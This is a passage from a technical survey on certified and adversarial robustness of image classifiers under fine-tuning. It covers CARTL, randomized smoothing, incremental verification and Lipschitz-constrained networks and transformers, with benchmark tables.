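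Accuracy fell by less than one point in these two cases. On a traffic-sign dataset, freezing both lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 88.9 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 30.2 to 34.5 percent. Chen and colleagues could not freeze the stored statistics in the trained layers because training then struggled to converge.

### CARTL

CARTL, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes both the original training and the fine-tuning. During adversarial training on the source data, it adds the penalty

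(λ/√d) · ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖,

where x̃ is the attacked version of image x, f gives the features after the layers that will later stay frozen, and d is the number of features. This pushes the frozen part to produce similar features for an image and its attacked version.

During fine-tuning, the method rescales the weights of each trained layer to

W* = β · W / σ(W),

where σ(W) is the estimated spectral norm and β is at most 1. It also replaces the sum in each residual connection with an average. Chen and colleagues call this non-expansive fine-tuning. The aim is to stop the trained layers from amplifying whatever difference remains between the features of clean and attacked images. Fine-tuning itself uses only clean images.

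The table shows the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 for different numbers of trained blocks, again as accuracy / accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, in percent.

| Blocks trained | Plain fine-tuning | Rescaled weights | Rescaled weights and feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2 / 25.2 | 83.7 / 26.3 | 85.5 / 28.5 |
| 6 | 86.9 / 25.4 | 86.9 / 28.0 | 87.8 / 30.9 |
| 8 | 90.8 / 18.5 | 90.9 / 30.0 | 91.3 / 29.3 |

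With eight trained blocks, rescaling the weights accounts for the whole gain of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues also report a gain of about 28 points over the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, but at an accuracy near 90 percent, where that penalty left almost no robustness. The method also raised accuracy under attack from 11.5 to 21.7 percent when fine-tuning CIFAR-10 models on house numbers, at the same clean accuracy, and from 30.3 to 47.3 percent when fine-tuning CIFAR-100 models on traffic signs.

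Accuracy under attack depended heavily on β, the limit on each layer's estimated norm. With eight trained blocks and the feature penalty, accuracy was 17.6 percent for β = 1, 21.6 percent for β = 0.6 and 29.3 percent for β = 0.4. Fine-tuning with β = 1 was no better than plain fine-tuning.

Rescaling lowers an upper bound on part of the network but does not certify the network's robustness. The method does not limit the norms of the frozen layers, so the bound for the whole network is unknown and may be very large. For convolutions, the method uses the norm of the reshaped kernel, estimated with a single step of power iteration. The norm of a convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel can be three times the norm of its reshaped kernel, so even at β = 0.4 a layer could have a norm of 1.2. Batch normalization can also undo the rescaling. Chen and colleagues report accuracy under attack but give no bound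 for the finished network.

Another drawback of the feature penalty is that whoever trains the source network must decide in advance how many layers a later user will freeze. A user who downloads a finished robust network can apply only the rescaling.

### Fine-tuning on attacked images

The most direct way to keep robustness is to continue adversarial training on the new data. Shafahi and colleagues compared this with training a new last layer on frozen features, starting from the same robust ImageNet network and using subsets of CIFAR-100. Adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness with many images per class, but with very few, the frozen features were better both on clean images and under attack. In the small-data settings where people usually fine-tune, both approaches had a higher average of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch.

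Adversarial fine-tuning takes more computation than training on frozen features because it has to attack every training image. Shafahi and colleagues found that it took about three times as much with three attack steps. It was also always less accurate on clean images.

Adversarial fine-tuning can also add robustness to an ordinary model. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on TinyImageNet and attacked the model on 15 other datasets. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, so it can handle classes it was never fine-tuned on. An earlier method of this kind made CLIP more robust on many datasets but substantially reduced its accuracy on clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that adversarial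 fine-tuning moves the weights further from the original model than ordinary fine-tuning does.

PMG-AFT adds two terms to the usual loss on attacked images. The first pulls the model's output on an attacked image towards the original CLIP's output on the same image, and the second pulls it towards the model's own output on the clean image. Its accuracy under attack was on average 4.99 percent higher than the best earlier method's, and its clean accuracy was 8.72 percent higher. The first term preserves the original CLIP's general knowledge of images, but the original CLIP is fragile under attack, so the robustness comes from training on attacked images.

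## Do other kinds of certificate survive fine-tuning?

Adversarial training does not prove robustness, so adversarially trained networks have no certificate for fine-tuning to preserve. Randomized smoothing and formal verification do prove robustness for networks with ordinary layers. The bound from randomized smoothing holds for any weights, much like the bound from a Lipschitz parameterization. Formal verification proves a statement about one particular set of weights, so researchers have looked for ways to transfer its proofs to changed networks.

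### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base model, into a smoothed classifier g, which returns f's most frequent answer over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this answer under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no perturbation shorter than

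R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

Salman, Yang and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class when noise δ is added to x. The slope of p in any unit direction u is the average of (δ · u)/σ² over the noise, with cases where f returns another class counted as zero. For any f, this slope cannot exceed √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ.

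A sharper bound uses the value of p. Among all base models with the same p(x), the slope is largest when the class fills everything on one side of a plane. That slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the φ terms cancel and the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A perturbation δ therefore lowers the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The two scores can become equal only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least their original difference, which gives the formula for R.

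This argument requires only that f returns a class for every input, so the bound of 1/σ still holds after fine-tuning, adding adapters, quantization or changing the normalization statistics. The base model f can even contain ordinary attention layers, whereas a Lipschitz parameterization has to bound the Lipschitz constant of every layer.

The bound depends on where the noise is added. Salman and colleagues add it to the original pixels and make normalization the first layer of the base model. If a fine-tuning script instead adds noise after normalizing with a standard deviation of 0.25, noise of size 0.25 is only 0.0625 in pixel units. Software that still uses σ = 0.25 would then report radii four times too large. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so running the fine-tuned base model once per image gives no guarantee.

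### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it by sampling. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the software uses a small sample to pick the likely winner and a larger one to find a lower limit on p_A that holds with a chosen confidence. Because p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ · Φ⁻¹ of this limit. If the limit is one half or less, the software abstains.

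Salman and colleagues use 100,000 samples per image and limit the probability of certifying a non-robust image to 0.1 percent. On a test set of 10,000 images, that allows up to 10 false certificates on average. With a Lipschitz certificate, false certificates can come only from software errors.

The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) uses 10,000 samples to save computation, which lowers the cap to about 3.2σ.

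### Fine-tuning without noise

Fine-tuning can make the base model wrong on more noisy copies of an image, even though the bound still holds. Suppose σ is 0.5, there are two classes, and the base model is right on 99 percent of the noisy copies. The certified radius is then 1.16. If fine-tuning on clean images lowers that share to 60 percent, the smoothed classifier g still gives the right answer, but the radius falls to 0.13. A 1-Lipschitz network loses certified radius in the same way when fine-tuning shrinks its margin.

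Experiments with training from scratch suggest that fine-tuning a smoothed model on clean images, the extreme case of too little training noise, could reduce its certified accuracy. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) compared models trained with and without noisy images, and the accuracy of those trained without them collapsed at a lower σ. Cohen and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 for prediction and varied the noise in training. Certified accuracy fell whenever the training noise differed from 0.5, and too little noise seemed worse than too much.

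Salman and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the noise throughout. They trained 110-layer ResNets on ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with 16 combinations of noise level and attack size. They then replaced the 1,000-class last layer with a new one for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned all the weights for 30 epochs.

Both stages used SmoothAdv, the paper's form of adversarial training. It averages the base model's class probabilities over a few noisy copies of an image, searches for a perturbation that makes the averaged prediction wrong, and trains on noisy versions of the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not prepare the model for the noise. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Each entry comes from the best model for that radius, so no single network achieves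 a whole row.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, from scratch | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv, from scratch | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |

Pre-training added 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but at most 1 point from radius 1.0 onwards. At the smallest radius, the software abstained on 0.9 percent of images, compared with 1.7 percent without pre-training. Smoothed classifiers can therefore have good certificates on a new dataset if fine-tuning repeats the noise and attacks used in pre-training. The comparison is with training from scratch on CIFAR-10, so it measures the benefit of pre-training, not how much certified accuracy the models kept after fine-tuning. It also doesn't show how clean fine-tuning would have affected these models.

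*Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) pre-trained one model on ImageNet with a mixture of noise levels, then fine-tuned it on clean photographs of pets. This model had better clean and certified accuracy than the alternatives it was compared with. On a dataset of flowers, training on clean images alone reached 92.2 percent clean accuracy but certified poorly, while the model pre-trained on mixed noise reached 87.5 percent and had the best certified accuracy in three of the settings tested. Noise tolerance can therefore survive clean fine-tuning if the pre-training is broad enough, although no theorem limits how much the votes can degrade.

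Noise tolerance can also come from outside the base model. *Denoised Smoothing* places a trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pre-trained classifier and certifies the pair. A user could then fine-tune the classifier on clean images and keep the denoiser, though the votes would still depend on how well the denoiser handles the new images.

### Why a verifier's proof lapses

A formal verifier takes one network, a set of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that every input in the set satisfies it. A small example, based on one by Wei and Liu in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, shows how the weights enter the proof. The network computes

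f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x),

and the task is to prove that the output stays between −2 and 12 for all x from −5 to 3.

The verifier computes a range for each term. The first lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 3, so the sum lies between 0 and 13. This range is too wide to prove the property because it does not account for the fact that the two terms are never large together. The verifier then splits the inputs at −1. The output lies between 2 and 10 for inputs from −5 to −1, and between 0 and 5 for inputs from −1 to 3, which completes the proof.

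That proof depends on the specific values of the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weight −2 to −2.5, the output at x = −5 is 12.5 and the property is false. The proof for a Lipschitz parameterization, by contrast, covers every value of the free parameters.

Verifying a network again from scratch takes a lot of computation. A network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ splits, and Brau and colleagues note that complete verification, which always determines whether the property holds, is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

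### Reusing the old proof

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, describes IVAN, a tool that stores the splits from the old proof as a tree and reuses them to speed up the new one. The verifier starts from the final pieces of the old tree. IVAN also removes splits that helped little and favours those that helped a lot. In the paper's worked example, a proof from scratch takes 9 range calculations, reusing the tree takes 5, and reusing the trimmed tree takes 3. The old proof serves only as a guide, so a bad split can slow the new proof but cannot produce a false certificate.

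The main experiments verified image classifiers and ACAS Xu aircraft networks after quantization. The table gives the overall speedup over verifying the quantized network from scratch.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
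| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The speedup is smaller for 8-bit weights in every row because coarser rounding changes the weights more. Long fine-tuning may change them more than 8-bit rounding does, and then the old tree would probably help even less.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the old tree is sufficient if only the last layer changes and the change is small. Suppose the property is that some combination C of the outputs is at least 0, and the old proof showed that it is at least m. If no input to the last layer is longer than η, the tree still proves the property as long as the Frobenius norm of the weight change is at most

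m / (‖C‖ · η).

For one class's lead over another, ‖C‖ is √2, so with m = 0.5 and η = 10 the limit is about 0.035. The limit applies to the old property, so it doesn't cover a last layer with new classes.

Other tools reuse different parts of a proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists FANC as another method for changed weights. FANC transfers ranges between approximate versions of a network. The paper's own method reuses work between different questions about one fixed network, so it would not help after fine-tuning.

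### Proofs that cover a range of weights

Wei and Liu make the proof tolerate weight changes by replacing each weight with an interval. In the small example, if the weight −2 can be any number from −2.1 to −1.9, the output lies between 1.9 and 10.5 on the first piece and between 0 and 5.1 on the second. One proof covers every value in the interval, so after fine-tuning the user only has to check that the weights are still within their intervals.

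The test used a four-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer that predicts human motion for a robot. The property to verify was that predicted speeds and accelerations stay within set limits. The network took a training step at each of 100 time points, and the verifier had to keep up with these updates. The table gives the average time per step and the coverage, the share of sampled inputs that the verifier could prove safe.

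| Method | Time in seconds | Coverage in percent |
|---|---|---|
| All layers change, from scratch | 11.55 | 93.70 |
| All layers change, old splits reused | 3.90 | 93.67 |
| All layers change, old splits and weight intervals | 0.43 | 93.14 |
| Only the last layer changes, from scratch | 11.40 | 94.38 |
| Only the last layer changes, all methods combined | 0.12 | 93.67 |

The combined method for the last layer also stores the ranges that reach that layer, because they do not change. On an image classifier, reusing old splits together with weight intervals reduced the time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

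The intervals allowed only five times the largest change in a single training step, which was about 0.0005, so five steps of that size in the same direction could reach the edge. Wider intervals leave room for more training, but they loosen the output ranges until the verifier can no longer prove the property. The method therefore suits a robot that makes many tiny adjustments better than an engineer who fine-tunes for thousands of steps. The engineer could preserve the proof for a run of any length by moving the weights back into the interval after each step, but Wei and Liu did not test whether a network can learn much under that limit.

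### Training to preserve the proof

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun change the training instead. Their certificate stores a range for every neuron. If the neurons in one layer stay within their ranges, so do those in the next, and the ranges in the last layer guarantee the certified property. Before retraining, they sample a few inputs from each certified region, label them with the old network and add them to the new data. During retraining, they penalize neurons that leave their ranges on these inputs. Afterwards they check each certificate. If a range no longer holds, they run the verifier again, and if that fails too, they adjust biases.

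If a neuron's weighted inputs sum to between 1 and 3 and its output has to stay between 0 and 4, any bias from −1 to 1 works, and the method picks the midpoint, 0. If the sum's range is wider than the output's, no bias works and the method has to first widen the output range. This happened in one of the 42 ACAS Xu networks, whose accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 percent in the repair.

The table compares plain retraining with the paper's method. The image classifiers first learned five classes and then the other five. The certificates covered 25 test images.

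| Network | Neurons | Proofs kept, plain | Proofs kept, their method | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 310 | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| MNIST | 864–944 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 46.9 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,827–4,582 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Census income | 139 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 81.9 | 82.6 |

Without the penalty or the repairs, the sampled inputs preserved every proof except one for ACAS Xu. Replacing them with 20 percent of the original training data preserved only 4 of the 25 proofs on CIFAR-10.

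A network can keep its proofs through retraining and still classify poorly. When Pham and Sun taught an MNIST classifier two digits at a time, all 25 proofs survived four rounds of retraining, but overall accuracy ended at 34.2 percent. The certificates covered only the digits 0 and 1, and accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 was zero. When retraining included a fifth of the old data, accuracy was 89.5 percent. The certified regions were also tiny. On CIFAR-10, each input value could change by only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

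### The methods compared

The table adds Lipschitz parameterizations for comparison.

| Method | What persists | What the user recomputes | Work per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz parameterization | the bound, for all weights | the margins | one forward pass | certain |
| Randomized smoothing | the bound 1/σ, for all base models | the votes | 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes | probabilistic |
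| Proof reuse (IVAN) | the splits, as a guide | the proof | one verifier run, often seconds or longer | certain |
| Weight intervals | the proof, inside the intervals | the proof, once a weight leaves its interval | none inside the intervals, otherwise a verifier run | certain |
| Certified continual learning | the proofs that pass the check | the failed proofs | a check of each stored range, sometimes a verifier run | certain |

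"Certain" here ignores rounding and software errors. Weight intervals and certified continual learning also save work only for inputs that already have a proof, so each new image needs its own verifier run. For a test set of 10,000 images, smoothing with 100,000 samples takes a billion forward passes, while a Lipschitz network takes 10,000. The verification methods worked on networks with at most about 10,000 neurons.

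Randomized smoothing, like Lipschitz layers, has a bound that survives any fine-tuning, but its certificates are probabilistic and take far more computation. Certified continual learning protects the predictions on particular images, which neither of these methods does. Its simplest step would also work for a Lipschitz network. A user could add a few old images, labelled with their old classes, to the fine-tuning data and use a loss that penalizes small margins on them. A forward pass would then show directly which certificates had survived.

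## What does the guarantee cost in accuracy, and which architectures can have it?

Lipschitz networks are much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. According to *CertViT*, an ordinary vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters classifies 72.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly. LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, has two billion parameters and classifies 57.0 percent correctly. Its certified accuracy is 41.2 percent at ε = 36/255.

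### Current results

LipNeXt (2026) and Lai and colleagues' BRONet (2025) have some of the best published results for Lipschitz networks. The percentages in the table come from the LipNeXt paper. "Generated images" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
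| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
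| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At a radius of 108/255, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8 percent of CIFAR-10 and 28.3 percent of CIFAR-100. Older networks still certify more at some radii. Without generated images, an AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0 percent of CIFAR-10 at 108/255, compared with 45.9 percent for the better of two LipNeXt versions, but its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower.

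The type of layer affects accuracy less than the training data does. Hu and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for models that control the Lipschitz constant in seven ways, including the Cayley transform, SOC and SLL, all trained with generated images. Their certified accuracy at radius 36/255 ranges only from 76.4 to 78.3 percent. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a percentage point of a LipNeXt model 23 times its size trained without them.

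### Why the figures do not share a scale

Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 is 74 percent accurate under attack. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7 percent at 36/255, but this doesn't show that it is more robust, because the two figures are for different perturbations.

Brau and colleagues do not state the perturbation size for the 74 percent figure. In the usual benchmark for adversarial training, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255. The difference is greater on larger images. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, so if all of them change by the same amount, a Euclidean certificate at 36/255 covers a change of only up to 0.09 of a brightness step.

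Neither set of perturbations contains the other. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 36/255 can change a single value by 36 steps, which exceeds the 8-step limit. Perturbations within the 8-step limit can have a Euclidean norm of up to 1.74, so a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of √2 · 1.74 ≈ 2.46 to certify an image against all of them using the Euclidean theorem. A certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of 0.20.

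Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound, so a network with 40 percent certified accuracy could be more robust than one with 50 percent attacked accuracy.

### A fair comparison after fine-tuning

To compare how robust a 1-Lipschitz network and an adversarially trained one remain after fine-tuning on the same new dataset, both must be tested with the same attacks on the same images, using the same Euclidean ε in units of the original pixels. The adversarially trained network should also have been trained against Euclidean perturbations. Certified accuracy is an extra result for the Lipschitz network.

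The source networks should be similar in size and pre-trained on the same images. In the table, generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3 to 9 points, a gain that could easily hide a difference between the methods.

A single fine-tuning recipe would not be fair to both adversarially trained and Lipschitz networks. Fine-tuning every layer on clean images can remove nearly all of an adversarially trained network's robustness, and a poorly chosen loss temperature can remove most of a Lipschitz network's certificates. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute, try several settings for each, and compare the resulting curves of clean accuracy against robustness. Training networks of both kinds from scratch on the new data would show how much of the final robustness came from pre-training.

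### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

In principle, a Lipschitz limit does not have to reduce a two-class classifier's accuracy. Let F(x) be the distance from x to the classifier's decision boundary, with a minus sign for one of the classes. The sign of F gives the same answers as the classifier, and F is 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs are on the same side of the boundary, their distances to it differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the line's length. Brau and colleagues note that such a function gives the largest possible certificate, the exact distance to the boundary.

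A network may still be unable to compute this function. Anil and colleagues proved, for a different distance measure, that GroupSort networks can approximate 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues report that Murari and colleagues have since proved a similar result for residual 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU. Brau and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, it is still unknown whether such results extend to functions with several outputs, which classifiers with more than two classes need.

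Some layers are more restricted. The BRO layer of Lai and colleagues computes its weight matrix from a free matrix V as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V has n independent columns, W reverses every vector in the n-dimensional space they span and leaves every vector perpendicular to that space unchanged. One such layer can therefore never become a rotation by 90 degrees. Fine-tuning can change this space, but it cannot change n while the columns stay independent. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers still perform about as well as networks of other orthogonal layers.

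LipNeXt is based on Hu and colleagues' claim that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can shift an image but cannot blur it or detect edges. The proof of this claim has a gap because it uses only the facts that the squared entries sum to 1 and the entries sum to 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions, and it preserves lengths on a three-pixel signal despite having three non-zero entries.

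The claim does hold if the image is at least twice as wide and high as the kernel. To preserve lengths, the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, a copy could be shifted so that only its first non-zero entry, in reading order, overlapped the original's last one, and the inner product of the two would not be zero.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts in place of convolutions. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

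### Capacity and data

Lai and colleagues argue that limited capacity makes it hard for Lipschitz networks to reach wide margins on all their training images. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels. LipNeXt's ImageNet results are consistent with this. On a 400-class subset, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent.

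Capacity is a less convincing explanation on small datasets. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that architectures built for robustness can fit their training images robustly but generalize poorly to new ones. They propose that robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, and prove that the difference can be extreme.

The proof uses inputs with d features. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last feature is always right, but an attacker can erase that feature with a perturbation of length δ. A robust classifier has to learn φ, and if φ is a random rule, knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others.

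For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the proof uses d = 23. This gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2 percent of them. The learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6 percent on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Prach and Lampert found a similar but less extreme pattern in real images. Some directions in the CIFAR-10 input space account for only a tiny part of the variation between images, yet a network given only these directions can classify the images well. A robust classifier can't rely on such small differences.

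Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with training data, and Brau and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5 percent. If that means percentage points, a gain of 20 points needs 16 times as many images, and 40 points needs 256 times as many. Adversarial training also scales poorly. The network with 74 percent accuracy under attack trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching the expected plateau of about 90 percent would take around 10³⁰ operations.

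### Learning a new task

No published experiment appears to compare how fast pre-trained Lipschitz and ordinary networks learn a new task. There is reason to expect Lipschitz networks to learn more slowly when the classes differ only in small details. If an image is 0.007 from the boundary between two classes, its margin in a 1-Lipschitz network is at most √2 · 0.007 ≈ 0.01. With two classes and τ = 1, this lowers the cross-entropy loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. An ordinary network can amplify the detail and lower the loss much further. Raising the loss temperature τ helps the Lipschitz network but does not increase the largest possible certified radius.

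Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so data requirements also matter. When Béthune and colleagues cut their CIFAR-10 training set to 2 percent of its size, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 9 points at τ = 1, or less than 2 points per halving. However, the network was small and started from random weights. Pre-training might reduce the drop further.

Training times are weaker evidence. Prach and Lampert usually trained their 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs before the final evaluation, compared with 100 for the ordinary network they used for randomized smoothing. They did not test whether the Lipschitz networks needed all 3,000.

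### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Engineers often fine-tune transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents an image or text as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Attention multiplies the tokens by trained matrices and replaces each token with a weighted average of all the results. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products between tokens.

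For example, take three tokens that are single numbers, x, s and −s, and set all the trained matrices to 1. The new value of the first token is

(x·e^(x²) + s·e^(xs) − s·e^(−xs)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xs) + e^(−xs)).

At x = 0, the output's slope with respect to x is (2s² + 1)/3. It is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,700 for s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s. The tokens s and −s affect the output through both the weights and the values being averaged.

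Kim and colleagues proposed a different score in 2021, the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the weights of s and −s then shrink rapidly as s grows, and the slope at x = 0 becomes

(1 + 4s²e^(−s²)) / (1 + 2e^(−s²)).

This is never above about 1.65 for any s. With 100 tokens at s and 100 at −s, it can reach about 6.6. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for distance-based attention gets worse as the sequence gets longer. The proof also requires the same matrix to produce the queries and the keys, which are the two sides of the comparison.

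LipsFormer, a vision transformer by Qi and colleagues, instead uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors. It also replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and gives each residual branch a small weight.

These changes do not set a fixed bound. Dividing a vector by its length has an unbounded slope near zero unless the code adds a small constant to the denominator. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that LipsFormer's official code may set this constant to zero, and that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training. CenterNorm also has trainable scales, so fine-tuning can raise its Lipschitz constant. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) notes that the LipsFormer paper reports neither a Lipschitz estimate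 nor robust accuracy.

### Lowering the bound of a pre-trained transformer

*CertViT* replaces the attention of a pre-trained transformer with the distance-based version and trains it with the other encoder layers frozen. It then alternates between two steps on each layer separately. One moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, which tends to lower the layer's norm. The other adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs on the training images close to the original ones. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

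The table shows results on ImageNet, with accuracies in percent. The bound before the procedure is for the network with distance-based attention.

| Model | Original accuracy | Final accuracy | Bound before | Bound after | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 2 · 10²⁷ | 10.9 | 21.7 |
| DeiT-T | 72.6 | 67.2 | 5 · 10²⁷ | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 1.1 · 10²⁸ | 72.9 | 0 |
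| ViT-B/16 | 78.8 | 73.2 | 1.4 · 10²⁹ | 1,720 | 0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 1.6 · 10³⁸ | 1.7 · 10⁹ | 0 |

All five models are more accurate than LipNeXt, four of them by at least 10 points, but only the two smallest have nonzero certified accuracy. Certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2 · L, where L is the bound on the model's Lipschitz constant. That margin is 2.2 for ViT-T/16, 15 for ViT-S/16 and 343 for ViT-B/16. The paper attributes the lack of certificates to the loose bound, which grows with model depth and size.

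The CertViT procedure does not hold the Lipschitz bound during further training, since its description of the final fine-tuning step includes no limit on the weights. Distance-based attention keeps a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys still share a matrix, but fine-tuning may make the bound much larger, so it has to be computed again.

Menon and colleagues got larger certificates by removing attention. Their model, LipShiFT, keeps the general layout of a transformer but mixes information between positions by shifting some channels, as LipNeXt does. On TinyImageNet, LipShiFT and CertViT's transformer have almost equal accuracy, at 36.2 and 36.3 percent, but LipShiFT certifies 28.1 percent of images at a radius of 36/255 and CertViT certifies 2.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT trained with generated images certifies 65.2 percent and CertViT's transformer certifies 33.1 percent.

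LipShiFT measures its bound by power iteration and keeps it low with the EMMA loss, so the bound must be recomputed after fine-tuning. Menon and colleagues also multiply the bound by 1 minus the dropout rate, the share of activations that training randomly sets to zero. This is justified only if the deployed network scales its activations down by the same factor. They call the adjustment empirical, so a user should check the code before relying on the radii.

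### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a Lipschitz bound from the start. They kept dot-product attention but divided the scores by the token dimension d instead of its square root. With an additional factor of 1/3, this attention is 1-Lipschitz if every token has a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They removed layer normalization and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. After every optimizer step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix, which also limits the size of the tokens.

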